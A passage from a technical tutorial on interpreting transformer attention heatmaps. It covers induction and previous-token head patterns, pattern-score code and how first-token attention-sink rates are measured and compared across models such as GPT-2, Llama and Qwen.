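Low precision can distort these figures when the first token receives nearly all the attention. The 16-bit format bfloat16 has no values between about 0.996 and 1, so a first weight of 0.999 rounds to 1. For such heads, loading the model in 32-bit precision and adding up the other weights gives a more accurate remainder than subtracting the first weight from 1.

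Whenever a plot leaves out the first column, print the hidden weight beside each row:

```python
hidden = A[:, 0]
rest = A[1:, 1:]
renormalised = rest / rest.sum(dim=-1, keepdim=True)
row_labels = [f"{t}  [hidden {h:.2f}]"
              for t, h in zip(labels[1:], hidden[1:])]
```

`rest` leaves out row 1, which would otherwise be 0 divided by 0. If row A belonged to the token "on", its label would be "4: on [hidden 0.90]". A reader who sees a bright 0.60 in that row can multiply it by the remaining 0.10 to recover the original weight of 0.06. The hidden figure is only a weight. Value-weighted maps, covered later, also account for the size of each value vector.

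## Recognising common patterns in the triangle

Most heatmaps contain one or more of the shapes below. The middle column gives the bright cells as (query position, key position).

| Shape | Bright cells | Behaviour it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Main diagonal | (i, i) | Each position attends to itself |
| Line just below the diagonal | (i, i−1) | A previous-token head |
| Fading band | (i, i), (i, i−1), (i, i−2) and so on, usually dimmer with distance | A local head, which averages over recent tokens |
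| Vertical stripe | (i, j) for a single j and most rows below it | Many queries attend to one position |
| Lower parallel diagonal | (i, i−k), only where the text repeats itself | A head that matches repeated text |
| Scattered cells | No fixed distance or column | A head that matches particular content |

The shapes reflect what the attention scores depend on. If a head's scores depend only on the distance between query and key, its bright cells form lines parallel to the diagonal. If they depend only on the key, the bright cells form columns. The last two shapes in the table usually mean that the scores depend jointly on the content of the query and the key.

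### Lines, bands and stripes

A head with a bright main diagonal moves no information between positions. It transforms the vector at each position and adds the result back at the same place, much as a feed-forward part does. The top-left cell is always 1, so the evidence for this behaviour has to come from lower rows. (A diagonal can also be another way of switching a head off, which comes up later.)

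A previous-token head copies information from each position to the next. A reader cannot identify one from row 2, because the previous token there is also the first token, and a head with a first-token stripe would have a high weight in the same cell.

Many real heads mix two shapes. The blog post *The previous token head and the "look-back-two" head* examines a small model with two attention layers and no feed-forward layers. It tests one previous-token head on random tokens, using only the position vectors, only the token vectors, or both. For a query at position 9, the position vectors alone put nearly all the attention on position 8, while the token vectors alone put it on BOS at position 1. With both, the head split most of its attention between positions 1 and 8 and gave about 0.07 each to positions 7 and 9. Its heatmap therefore has a line below the diagonal and a first-token stripe.

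Another head in the same layer produces a band. With word order alone, it gives 0.59 to the token two places back, 0.28 to the previous token and about 0.10 to the token three places back. Adding the token vectors spreads the attention over roughly the last five tokens. So a band can be brightest a column or two to the left of the diagonal.

A vertical stripe starts at the diagonal and runs down. If every comma in a text has a stripe below it, the head probably attends to commas. If each stripe stops where the next one begins, the stripes form a descending staircase, and the head attends to the most recent comma. In its review of earlier work, *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models* (Katzy, Popescu and colleagues, 2026) notes that heads that attend to rare words also produce stripes. The first-token stripe is unusual because it stays in place when the word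 at position 1 changes.

Scattered cells are the hardest to interpret. The bright cells that link "it" to "chicken" and "road" in the earlier example depend on what the words mean, so their position in the grid varies from text to text. Finding what such cells have in common requires comparing heatmaps from many texts.

*Induction Meets Biology* (2026) describes similar patterns in models trained on proteins, which are chains of amino acids. Some heads attend at a fixed distance and produce a diagonal, others favour particular amino acids and produce vertical stripes, and others link the two copies of a repeated segment. These models have no causal mask, so each copy can attend to the other, and the repeat produces two partial diagonals, one on each side of the main diagonal. In a causal model, only the lower one can appear.

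### A repeated sequence of random tokens

In ordinary text, a single bright cell often has several possible explanations. A head that attends from "cat" to "The" may be attending to the previous token, the first token or the noun's article. A sequence of random tokens has no grammar or meaning, and repeating the sequence adds one known relationship that a head can detect.

The grid below is for a text with BOS at position 1, five different random tokens at positions 2 to 6, and the same five again at positions 7 to 11. The letters a to e stand for the random tokens. P marks the cells where a previous-token head attends, D where a duplicate-token head attends (to an earlier copy of the current token), and I where an induction head attends.

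```
        1  2  3  4  5  6  7  8  9 10 11
      BOS  a  b  c  d  e  a  b  c  d  e
 1 BOS  ·
 2 a    P  ·
 3 b    ·  P  ·
 4 c    ·  ·  P  ·
 5 d    ·  ·  ·  P  ·
 6 e    ·  ·  ·  ·  P  ·
 7 a    ·  D  I  ·  ·  P  ·
 8 b    ·  ·  D  I  ·  ·  P  ·
 9 c    ·  ·  ·  D  I  ·  ·  P  ·
10 d    ·  ·  ·  ·  D  I  ·  ·  P  ·
11 e    ·  ·  ·  ·  ·  D  I  ·  ·  P  ·
```

Position 7 holds the second `a`. From there, a previous-token head attends to position 6. A duplicate-token head attends to position 2, where `a` first appeared, and an induction head attends to position 3, which holds the token that followed the first `a`. In row 11, the induction head attends to position 7, because the second `a` followed the first `e`. This raises the probability of `a` as the next token, which would begin a third copy of the sequence.

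An induction head depends on the work of a head in an earlier layer:

1. A previous-token head attends from position 3 to position 2 and writes into the stream at position 3 that the token before it was a.
2. In a later layer, the induction head's query at position 7 looks for a position that came after an a. The key at position 3 matches because of what the previous-token head wrote there.
3. The induction head copies b from position 3 into the stream at position 7, which raises the probability of b as the next token. The token at position 8 is indeed b.

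Katzy and colleagues credit the induction diagonal to the 2021 paper by Elhage and colleagues. They credit Olsson and colleagues' *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) with the evidence that induction heads support in-context learning, which is a model's ability to pick up a pattern from the text in front of it without further training.

None of the tokens at positions 2 to 6 has appeared before, so the induction head has nothing to match and typically puts most of its weight on column 1 in those rows. Its heatmap on this text therefore has a first-token stripe in the upper half and a diagonal parallel to the main one in the lower half.

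Without a BOS token at the start of the text, a test that relies on the first pair of tokens could miss a working induction head. In the two-layer model from *The previous token head and the "look-back-two" head*, the average probability of b after the second a was 0.055 when the text began with BOS, a and b, but 0.0000072 when it began directly with a and b. The author suspects that the model handles position 1 differently because its training texts always had BOS there.

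Copies of five tokens are long enough to explain the test but too short to run it, because the induction cells are all four columns to the left of the diagonal, and a local head that attends four places back would light them too. With 25 tokens in each copy, as in the blog post *Attention sink*, the induction cells are 24 columns from the diagonal, and few local heads would reach them. Changing the length of the copies is a further check, because an induction diagonal moves when the length changes, while the line from a head that attends a fixed distance back stays in the same place in both copies.

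In ordinary text, the same diagonals appear as short segments. If positions 50 to 53 repeat a four-token phrase from positions 20 to 23, a duplicate-token head has a segment from (50, 20) to (53, 23), and an induction head has one from (50, 21) to (53, 24). The segments differ by only one column, so checking the axis numbers helps distinguish them.

### Pattern scores

A pattern score turns the visual test into a number by averaging the weights in the cells where a pattern should appear. With N random tokens in each copy, the second copy occupies positions N+2 to 2N+1, and for each position i in it:

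- the previous-token score is the average weight in cell (i, i−1);
- the duplicate-token score is the average weight in cell (i, i−N);
- the induction score is the average weight in cell (i, i−N+1).

This code computes all three, using the GPT-2 model and tokenizer loaded earlier:

```python
N, layer, head = 25, 5, 1
half = torch.randperm(10_000)[:N]        # N different tokens
bos = torch.tensor([tok.bos_token_id])
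ids = torch.cat([bos, half, half])[None]

with torch.no_grad():
    out = model(ids, output_attentions=True)
A = out.attentions[layer][0, head]

q = torch.arange(N + 1, 2 * N + 1)       # second copy, from 0
previous = A[q, q - 1].mean()
duplicate = A[q, q - N].mean()
induction = A[q, q - N + 1].mean()
```

Averaging over several random sequences makes the scores more stable.

The name "induction score" can refer to different cells. In *Attention sink*, the printed formula for the score describes the duplicate-token diagonal, but the code next to it reads the induction diagonal. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) defines the score as the attention to the previous occurrence of the current token, and notes that this measures the duplicate-token pattern, on which a perfect induction head would score 0. To count induction heads, the paper uses attention to the token after that occurrence,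 with a threshold of 0.15, and finds 100 among 1,088 heads from several models. The blog post uses a threshold of 0.4. Counts of induction heads from different studies are hard to compare unless the cells, the threshold and the test text all match.

The code in *Attention sink* also averages the entire diagonal, which includes two cells from the first copy. One of them is in column 1, where an unmatched query often puts most of its weight. A head that attends only to BOS would therefore score 1/27 (0.04) with 25 tokens per copy, which is a harmless error, but 1/7 (0.14) with 5 tokens per copy, just below a threshold of 0.15.

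TransformerLens has a built-in detector for these three kinds of head, in the module `transformer_lens.head_detector`. The user supplies a text, and the tool makes a grid with 1 in the expected cells and 0 elsewhere. By default, the score is the share of the head's total attention that falls in the expected cells. On the 11-token text above, an ideal induction head would score only 5/11, or about 0.45, because the total includes the six rows with no match.

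The `exclude_bos` option leaves out attention to BOS, which raises that score to 1. But it also gives a score of 1 to a head that puts 0.98 on BOS and 0.02 on the induction cell in each row of the second copy. Renormalising a heatmap after hiding its first column causes the same problem, and the solution is again to report both numbers.

Bands and scattered cells have no exact set of expected cells, so researchers often use the entropy of a row to measure how widely it spreads its attention. For weights p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy in bits is

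H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

The entropy of a row's attention weights is 0 bits when one key has all the weight and 3 bits when eight keys share it equally. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* calls a head diffuse if it has no dominant pattern and an entropy of at least 3 bits. Row i has i cells and a maximum entropy of log₂ i bits, so no row before the eighth can reach 3 bits.

### Catalogues of whole models

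Researchers first found most of these shapes one at a time, often while studying something else. *Why Attention Patterns Exist* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) mentions retrieval heads, sink heads and diagonal traces among the individual patterns in earlier work. Several newer projects sort every head in a model by its heatmaps.

The first-token stripe and other sinks are among the most common patterns. Ermakov (2026), in *Pattern-Based Matrix Analysis Under Permutations*, compared the attention heads of three models with nine templates, including bands, blocks and an "arrowhead". In a causal grid with tokens in their usual order, the arrowhead is one full column plus the main diagonal, which roughly matches a sink. On 20 Wikipedia passages of 512 tokens each, the arrowhead was the best match for 69% of head-passage pairs in GPT-2, 67% in Qwen2.5-0.5B and 80% in Qwen2.5-7B.

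In the first three or four layers of each model, heads mostly matched the block templates, and Ermakov found that most heads with the block label were wide local heads. The arrowhead dominated the later layers, except for the last two layers of Qwen2.5-0.5B. A few heatmaps picked at random from the middle of a model should therefore show mostly bright columns.

These percentages do not mean that most heads only attend to a sink, because Ermakov's score uses squared weights, which emphasises the brightest cells. If a row puts 0.7 on the first token and 0.3 on a relevant noun, the first token accounts for 84% of the squared weight. There is also no template for the lower parallel diagonal. The induction heads that *Attention sink* identified in GPT-2 attend mostly to the first token on ordinary text, so many heads of this kind would probably receive the arrowhead label.

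Ermakov's method can reorder the positions before comparing a grid with a template, so a sink in column 40 counts the same as one in column 1. In Qwen2.5-7B, the reordering raised the arrowhead share from 61% to 80%, because the sink was on a later token in a quarter of the passages.

Katzy and colleagues started without templates. They collected heatmaps from StarCoder2, a family of code models, as the models filled in missing pieces of Java programs. They then trained an image model on 72 million of these heatmaps by hiding half of each one and having the model reconstruct it, and grouped the heatmaps by the image model's internal representations.

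The groups included vertical lines, patterns like those of an induction head but spread over several tokens, and square structures with bright diagonals, which recurred at different sizes. Katzy and colleagues suggest treating a heatmap as a combination of smaller motifs, rather than giving each head a single label. The previous-token head above fits this description, since its heatmap has both a line and a stripe.

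The shapes were similar across model sizes. An image model trained on heatmaps from the 3-billion-parameter StarCoder2 had an average error of 0.0078 on heatmaps from the 7-billion-parameter version, compared with 0.0072 for an image model trained on the larger version's heatmaps. Katzy and colleagues could also use the heatmaps to predict whether StarCoder2's completion was correct, with an accuracy of 55% to 70%, depending on the task.

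Another project, *Motifs in Attention Patterns of Large Language Models*, offers interactive tools for finding heads whose heatmaps look alike. It calculates hand-designed features for each heatmap and uses them to place it as a point in a space. A head run on many texts becomes a cloud of points, and the distance between two clouds shows how much the heads differ. This keeps the variation between texts, which a single label for each head would lose.

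That variation can be large. In Ermakov's study, heads usually labelled "arrowhead" got that label on 96% to 99% of the passages, while other heads got their usual label on only 64% to 74%. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* found that 77% to 87% of heads kept the same role on newly drawn examples. A sink is therefore easy to confirm from a few texts, but other labels need more.

### How far to trust a shape

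A head whose attention pattern has a stable shape may still have several roles. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs* (2024) reviewed every head in the smallest GPT-2 by looking for recognisable features in what the attention layers write to the residual stream. It estimated that at least 90% of the 144 heads have several unrelated roles. The estimate depends on human judgement of which roles are unrelated, but it suggests that a label such as "previous-token head" usually describes only part of what a head does.

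In the HeadVis study of Claude Haiku 3.5, one early head links pieces of years, pieces of long words and successive line breaks. Years and two-piece words light cells just below the diagonal, so on a text full of dates the head could be mistaken for a previous-token head. On a text with many short lines, it would also light cells far from the diagonal, where the rows and columns of line breaks meet.

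To check whether these were three separate behaviours, Luger and colleagues compared the head's queries, keys and outputs for the token pairs that produced its largest outputs. In all three comparisons, the pairs formed a separate cluster for each behaviour. However, the heatmaps suggested a rule that covered the years 1000 to 1999, but when the researchers tried each year in a fixed sentence, the head attended strongly only for the years 1000 to 1986.

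The usual test for induction heads can also miss some of them. In the middle layers of Haiku 3.5, Luger and colleagues found "fuzzy" induction heads that match related content instead of identical tokens. In one poem, a head attended from the end of "gleam" to the line break after "dream". The word "gleam" had not appeared before, so ordinary induction had nothing to match. The head matched the "ee" sound at the end of a line, then copied the line break. Other heads matched translations, opposites, or "aunt" with "uncle". The test uses random tokens, which have no rhymes or translations, so a low induction score rules out only induction on identical tokens.

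Some heads make sense only when their behaviour is described more generally. Earlier research had identified a head in Haiku 3.5 that picks out the correct answer to multiple-choice questions, but the texts that activated it most strongly in HeadVis contained no such questions. From a handful of examples, Luger and colleagues concluded that the head probably finds whatever content earlier layers have marked as relevant and copies it. Their best guess is that the head has a single behaviour, but they have no description precise enough to test on every example.

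The hardest case was a middle-layer head that mostly linked places, people and teams. To look for a pattern, the researchers wrote 185 sentences that each listed five cities and said they were all in the same country, although one was foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of the other four.

The head's internal vectors supported this reading. The researchers compared country queries with city keys using cosine similarity, which runs from −1 (opposite directions) to 1 (the same direction). After they subtracted the average query and key, the similarity was −0.47 between a country and its own cities and about 0 between a country and other cities. In the residual stream, before the head's query and key matrices are applied, a country and its own cities had a similarity of 0.17, so the head reverses an association the model already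 has. A heatmap of one such sentence would show a bright cell between a country and a city, which would be easy to misread as the head linking countries to their own cities.

On ordinary text, the same head's attention pattern was much less tidy. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, it attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to "a", in "we've had a real laugh", with a weight of 0.87. Nothing about the two words explains the connection. The weight fell to 0.08 when the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", and to 0.10 when they replaced it with "Lusaka", Zambia's capital.

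The explanation was that a head in an earlier layer had attended from "a" to "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian nonprofit organization, and written information about Zambia into the stream at "a". The later head could then connect Ivory Coast with a position that carried information about a different country. When the researchers tried 51 other African countries, the median weight was 0.27, well above Zambia's 0.08 but far below 0.87. A mismatch between countries therefore explains only part of the attention from "Ivory".

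The "a" column shows why axis labels can mislead in deeper layers, since a token label doesn't identify the information its position holds. The bright cells in that position's row in earlier layers' heatmaps show which positions earlier heads drew on when they wrote to it, and so what a later head might be reading from it.

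## Measuring how much attention the first token receives

Llama 3.1-8B produces 1,024 heatmaps for every text, too many to compare with another model's by eye. Researchers therefore reduce the first column of each heatmap to one number. The sink rate is the percentage of the model's heads for which that number is high.

### From a column to a percentage

Gu and colleagues count a head as having a first-token sink when its average weight in column 1 is above a threshold, usually 0.3. The sink rate is the fraction of heads that have one.

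If Aᵢ₁ is the weight that query position i puts on position 1, and the text has T tokens, the average for one head is

α = (A₁₁ + A₂₁ + A₃₁ + …) / T

with one term for each of the T rows. The first term is always 1, so α lies between 1/T and 1. The same calculation works for any other column k, except that the average covers only rows k to T, because earlier rows can't attend to position k.

Here are four made-up heads on a four-token text. The first is the grid for "The cat sat on".

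| Head | Column 1, rows 1 to 4 | α (all rows) | Average of rows 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The cat sat on" | 1.00, 0.20, 0.08, 0.07 | 0.34 | 0.08 |
| Even spread | 1.00, 0.50, 0.33, 0.25 | 0.52 | 0.29 |
| Previous-token head | 1.00, 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| First-token stripe | 1.00, 0.90, 0.86, 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.91 |

All four values of α are above 0.3, so the sink rate is 100%, although only the last head has a stripe. Raising the threshold to 0.8 lowers the rate to 25%. Keeping the threshold at 0.3 and averaging only rows 3 and 4 also gives 25%.

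The main problem here is that the text is short. A head that spreads its attention evenly has an α of 0.314 on nine tokens and 0.293 on ten, so at a threshold of 0.3 it counts as having a sink on any text of nine tokens or fewer. The previous-token head would have an α of only 0.08 on 64 tokens if it kept putting 0.05 on the first token in every later row.

This code computes the rate for the GPT-2 model loaded earlier, on the first 64 tokens of a longer text:

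```python
def sink_rate(attentions, eps=0.3, first_row=0):
    rates = []
    for A in attentions:                  # (1, heads, T, T)
        column = A[0, :, first_row:, 0].float()
        alpha = column.mean(dim=-1)       # one value per head
        rates.append((alpha > eps).float().mean())
    return torch.stack(rates)             # one rate per layer

ids = tok(long_text, return_tensors="pt")["input_ids"][:, :64]
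with torch.no_grad():
    out = model(ids, output_attentions=True)

by_layer = sink_rate(out.attentions)
print(by_layer, by_layer.mean())
```

### Settings that change the rate

Gu and colleagues found that the rate tended to fall as the text grew longer, and that it fell more at higher thresholds. Part of this is arithmetic. A head that puts 0.29 on the first token in every row after the first has an α of 0.301 on 64 tokens and 0.296 on 128, because the compulsory 1 in row 1 counts for less in the longer text. At a threshold of 0.3, that head would drop out of the count without any change in its behaviour. Longer texts also contain more keys that can receive attention.

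Gu and colleagues see no principled way to choose the threshold. They chose 0.3 because it was fairly strict without being very sensitive to sequence length, though comparisons still need a fixed length.

Another option is to leave out the top rows, as *Before Attention Sinks Form* (Yang and Song, 2026) does by skipping the first 16 queries and averaging the rest of the column (`first_row=16` in the code above). On a 64-token text, a head that spreads its attention evenly then averages 0.028 instead of 0.074, so a threshold of 0.3 is more than ten times the even-spread level rather than four times. The paper also divides the measured attention by the even-spread level, which makes texts of different lengths easier to compare.

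Any threshold discards information. Ten heads with an α of 0.31 have a sink rate of 100%, while ten heads with an α of 0.29 have a rate of 0%. One remedy is to report the rate at several thresholds, as Yang and Song do at 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. Another is to drop the threshold. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) uses α itself as each head's score and averages it over the heads in a layer.

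Even α doesn't show how attention to the first token varies across rows. A head with an α of about 0.5 might put half its weight on the first token in every row, or all its weight there in half of the rows and none in the others. You can only distinguish these cases by plotting the first token's column.

With several texts, the order of averaging matters too. Suppose a head has an α of 0.9 on half of the texts and 0.1 on the rest. Averaging α across the texts first gives 0.5, so the head counts as having a sink. Calculating a rate for each text first and then averaging the rates counts the head as only half a head with a sink.

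### Results at a threshold of 0.3

Gu and colleagues measured several open models on natural text and on tokens drawn at random from the model's vocabulary. They also compared base models with their chat versions, which were trained further to follow instructions. All figures are percentages of heads.

| Model | Base model, natural text | Base model, random tokens | Chat model |
|---|---|---|---|
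| GPT2-XL | 77.0 | 70.3 | – |
| Mistral-7B | 97.5 | 75.2 | 88.3 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 92.5 | 90.1 | 92.9 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 91.7 | – | 90.9 |
| LLaMA3-8B | 99.0 | 91.2 | 98.9 |

Most heads in these models have a first-token sink even when the text is meaningless, so the sink can't depend mainly on what the first word means or how it relates to the rest. But random tokens do lower the rate in every model, by 22 percentage points in Mistral-7B and by 2 to 8 points in the others. (Random tokens here are all drawn separately. A text that repeats one token behaves very differently, which comes up later.)

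The subject of the text makes little difference. Gu and colleagues took 100 samples from each of 17 sources, including Wikipedia, GitHub, legal documents and emails. The rates were similar across sources at thresholds of 0.2 and 0.3, and varied slightly at 0.4.

Chat training also changes the rate by less than one point in three of the four pairs. Mistral-7B is again the exception, with a drop of nine points. Gu and colleagues conclude that sinks come from the original training on large amounts of text, which a later section covers.

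The relationship with model size is less clear. Gu and colleagues found sinks even in Pythia-14M, which has 14 million parameters. In their main text, they report a clear increase with size only within the Pythia family, but in their appendix they describe an increase within model families more generally. The two LLaMA2 models in the table show no increase. Differences in sink strength between families are also not a guide to quality. OPT models have stronger sinks than Pythia models of similar size, but perform about the same on a standard test of language understanding.

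First-token sinks are also common in Jamba models, which mostly use Mamba layers instead of attention layers. Only 4 of their 32 layers have attention heads. The sink rate among those heads is 88.5% in Jamba-v0.1 and 87.9% in Jamba-1.5 Mini.

### Results at a threshold of 0.8

Barbero and colleagues used a much stricter threshold to compare three sizes of Llama 3.1 on 170 prompts. The last column below follows from their figures.

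| Model | Layers | Heads | Sink rate at 0.8 | Heads that do not count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 1,024 | 46.0% | about 550 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 80 | 5,120 | 73.5% | about 1,360 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 126 | 16,128 | 78.3% | about 3,500 |

Barbero and colleagues found stronger sinks in larger models. Their 78.3% for the 405B model is not directly comparable with the 99.0% for LLaMA3-8B, because the percentages come from different thresholds and different texts, and LLaMA3-8B is also an earlier model than Llama 3.1.

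The measured rate depends heavily on these settings. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a rate of 93.7% for Llama 3.1-8B at the lower threshold of 0.3, on texts of up to 64 tokens that start with BOS. That is about twice the 46.0% that Barbero and colleagues report for the same model at 0.8. The texts differ, so the threshold may not explain the whole gap, but many heads in this model probably have an α between 0.3 and 0.8.

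This may also be why a size trend is hard to see at 0.3. If the 8B model is already at 94%, larger models have almost no room to score higher. The rise at 0.8 suggests that a larger share of heads in the bigger models attend almost entirely to the first token. The number of other heads, which often attend elsewhere, still grows from about 550 in the 8B model to about 3,500 in the 405B model.

The 78.3% is a share of heads, but Barbero and colleagues describe it in their introduction as almost 80% of the attention in a typical prompt, which is a different quantity. If eight out of ten heads have an α of 0.81 and the other two have an α near 0, the sink rate at 0.8 is 80%, but the first token receives only 65% of the attention. If all ten heads have an α of 0.79, the first token receives 79% of the attention, but the sink rate at 0.8 is 0%.

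The sink rate limits what the average share of attention can be. In the 405B model, 78.3% of heads have an α between 0.8 and 1, and the rest have an α between 0 and 0.8, so the average over all heads must be between 0.63 and 0.96. The sink rate is consistent with an average near 0.80 but doesn't establish it.

The sink rate formula printed by Barbero and colleagues can also mislead readers. They define αᵢⱼ as the weight of query i on key j, but the formula as written averages α₁ⱼ over j, which is row 1 of the heatmap. The only allowed weight in that row is 1, so every head in every model would have an average of 1/T, and the sink rate at 0.8 would be 0% on any text of two or more tokens. The reported results only make sense if the formula averages αⱼ₁, which runs down column 1.

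The same check works for any paper or code. A full row sums to 1, so averaging it gives 1/T for every head. In the code above, `A[0, :, :, 0]` takes column 1 of every head, while `A[0, :, 0, :]` would take row 1. *First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics* (2026) correctly puts the query index first in its formula and sums over queries.

### The profile over layers

Sinks are more common in later layers than in the first two. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (Xiao, Tian and colleagues, 2023) averaged the attention scores of Llama-2-7B over 256 sentences of 16 tokens each. Recent tokens received the most attention in layers 0 and 1, but in later layers the first token dominated in all heads.

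In *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found the same profile on Wikipedia text. The average weight on the first token was low in the initial layers, rose suddenly around layer 2 and stayed high. Their results for Llama-3-8B were similar.

"All heads" is slightly too strong, since Gu and colleagues' rate for LLaMA2-7B implies that about 77 of its 1,024 heads have no sink. Layers 0 and 1 contain 64 heads, so if none of those had a sink, only about 13 heads in the rest of the model would lack one.

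Peng and colleagues argue that a single average over all layers hides such differences. They recalculated the rate without the first one, two or three layers, both with and without a BOS token. Subtraction then gives the rate for each of those layers. For example, without BOS, Llama 3.1-8B has a rate of 89.40% over all 32 layers and 92.28% over the last 31, so layer 0's rate is 32 × 89.40 − 31 × 92.28, or about 0%. The same method gives the other figures below, to within about 0.3 points.

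| Llama 3.1-8B | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| With BOS | 37% | 99% | 100% |
| Without BOS | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The sudden rise comes one layer earlier when the text starts with BOS. From layer 2 onwards, BOS makes almost no difference to the rate in this model.

Removing BOS lowers the overall rate from 93.7% to 89.4% in Llama 3.1-8B and from 90.3% to 79.5% in Llama 3.2-1B. Both models lose their sinks only in layers 0 and 1. The drop is larger in the 1B model because those two layers make up an eighth of its 16 layers but only a sixteenth of the 8B model's, so it doesn't show that the smaller model depends more on BOS. In Mistral-7B-v0.3, however, the rate falls from 87.5% to 1.9% without BOS, and excluding the early layers doesn't restore it.

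The number of layers could also affect the comparison between the Llama 3.1 models. If layers 0 and 1 had no sinks at all, the highest possible rate would be 93.8% for the 8B model and 98.4% for the 405B model. The number of layers could therefore explain at most about 5 points of the 32-point difference at a threshold of 0.8.

In other model families, attention to the first token rises at different depths. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) reports that the first-token sink starts at layer 1 in Llama-3.1-8B, layer 2 in the 0.6B and 1.7B versions of Qwen3, and layer 6 in the versions from 4B to 32B. A heatmap from layer 4 might therefore have a bright first column in a Llama model but not in a larger Qwen3 model.

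The starting layer can also depend on the text. Yang and Song define it as the first layer where at least half of the heads have a sink, using their average over later queries. In one set of 50 prompts for Qwen3, the sink started at layer 3 for 10 prompts and at layer 7 for the other 40. With 256-token prompts, it started at layer 7 for 499 of 500. In GLM-Z1, the starting layer still varied at that length. Papers define the start differently, so a one-layer gap, such as layer 6 versus layer 7 for Qwen3, may not mean much.

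The profile doesn't always stay flat after the rise. Barbero and colleagues found that the middle layers of the Llama 3.1 models had more heads without a strong sink than the other layers did. Both the average over layers and the rate for each layer are therefore worth reporting, and the code above prints both.

### Recent models with other kinds of attention

Outside researchers need a model's weights to compute its heatmaps, so their measurements cover open models. Several recent open models don't use standard attention in every layer, so a single sink rate can be misleading for them.

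Yang and Song found that in Qwen3.6, released in 2026, sinks can appear in one layer, vanish in a later one and then return, so a single starting layer isn't enough to describe where they occur. For GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open-weight model, they measured only later layers with full attention, because whether a query can attend to position 1 depends on the type of layer.

The layer type matters because a sliding window can limit α. If the window covers 128 tokens and the text has 1,000, only the first 128 rows can put any weight on position 1. The highest possible α is then 0.128, so no head in that layer can pass a threshold of 0.3. On a 64-token text, the window has no effect, and a head in the same layer could have an α close to 1. For models with both full-attention and sliding-window layers, it makes sense to calculate a separate rate for each type.

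Some models add a learned sink to the softmax, an extra number in the denominator that absorbs attention without belonging to any token, so the weights of the real tokens add up to less than 1. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) points out that in models such as DeepSeek-V4 (2026), the learned sink doesn't always absorb all the spare attention, and the first token can still receive a substantial share.

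Suppose a head's learned sink takes 0.60 of the attention and the first token takes 0.25 in every row of a long text. The heatmap's first column is fairly dim, and the head doesn't count as having a sink at a threshold of 0.3, even though the two sinks together take 0.85 of its attention. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* recommends adding the two weights when estimating how active such a head is. In a heatmap of the real tokens alone, rows that add up to 0.40 instead of 1 can be a warning sign.

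## How a head uses the first token when nothing else matches

An induction head that finds no earlier match still has to attend to something, because each row of attention weights adds up to 1. It can put most of its weight on a position with a very short value vector, so that its output leaves the residual stream almost unchanged. Such an output is called a no-op. Barbero and colleagues trace the idea back to papers from 2019, some of which called it "null attention". In most trained language models, heads use the first token for this purpose.

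### A high default score and a short value

To act as a no-op, a head needs a position whose key scores higher than the other keys by default and whose value vector is short. The high score gives that position most of the weight when nothing else matches, whereas an ordinary score would give it only about an even share. Because the value is short, this weight adds little to the residual stream. If the value were full-length, the head would add the same large vector at every unmatched position.

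*A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) proves the second condition for the extreme case, where a head puts all its weight on one position. The head's output is then zero only if the value vector at that position is zero. The same paper describes small models trained to output zero for some inputs and copy the others, so a head that always output zero could not solve the task. In the trained models, one token had a value vector close to zero, and the inputs that required a zero output attended to it.

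Suppose a query can attend to 1,000 keys. The first key has a score of 9.1, and the other 999 each have a score of 0. The first value vector has length 0.05, and the others each have length 1.

1. Raising e to the power of each score gives 8,955 for the first key and 1 for each of the others.
2. The first key's weight is 8,955 / (8,955 + 999), or 0.90. The other 999 keys share the remaining 0.10.
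3. The first position adds a vector of length 0.90 × 0.05, or 0.045. The others add at most 0.10, so the length of the output is at most 0.145.

The output reaches that limit only if all the other values point the same way. If they point in unrelated directions, they mostly cancel, and the output's length is close to 0.045.

Now suppose that one of the 999 keys matches the query and scores 11.4. Its exponential is 89,322, which gives it a weight of 0.90. The first key's weight falls to 0.09, and the remaining 998 keys share 0.01. The output, which was almost nothing before, now has a length of at least 0.88 and is nearly a full copy of the matching value.

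Weaker matches have much less effect when a sink is present:

| Score of the matching key | Its weight with the sink | Its weight without the sink |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.01 | 0.13 |
| 7 | 0.10 | 0.52 |
| 9.1 | 0.47 | 0.90 |
| 11.4 | 0.90 | 0.99 |

With the sink, a key needs a score of 9.2 to take half the weight, up from 6.9 without it. The sink also absorbs the weight that would otherwise go to the other 998 tokens. Without it, a row with no match would spread its weight evenly, and the output would be an average of all the value vectors. The length of that average could range from almost 0 to 1, depending on how much the values in that text cancel.

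### Longer texts need a larger margin

If the sink competes with n other keys, all with the same score, it needs the following lead over them to take a weight of w:

margin = ln n + ln(w / (1 − w))

For a weight of 0.90, the second term is always 2.2. The first grows with the length of the text, by 2.3 for every tenfold increase in n.

| Keys in the row | Margin needed for a weight of 0.90 | Weight if the margin stays at 9.1 |
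|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.8 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 9.1 | 0.90 |
| 10,000 | 11.4 | 0.47 |
| 100,000 | 13.7 | 0.08 |

If the first token's score exceeds the other tokens' scores by a fixed margin, the first-token stripe fades towards the bottom of a long heatmap, even though the queries there don't match any other token better.

The scores in a real row also vary, and the exponential gives the highest ones the most weight. If the other scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2, the sink's lead over their average has to be about 2 larger than the value in the table.

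### Key angles and value lengths in trained models

A dot product equals the length of the query times the length of the key times the cosine of the angle between them. A key can therefore get a high score by being long or by pointing in nearly the same direction as the query.

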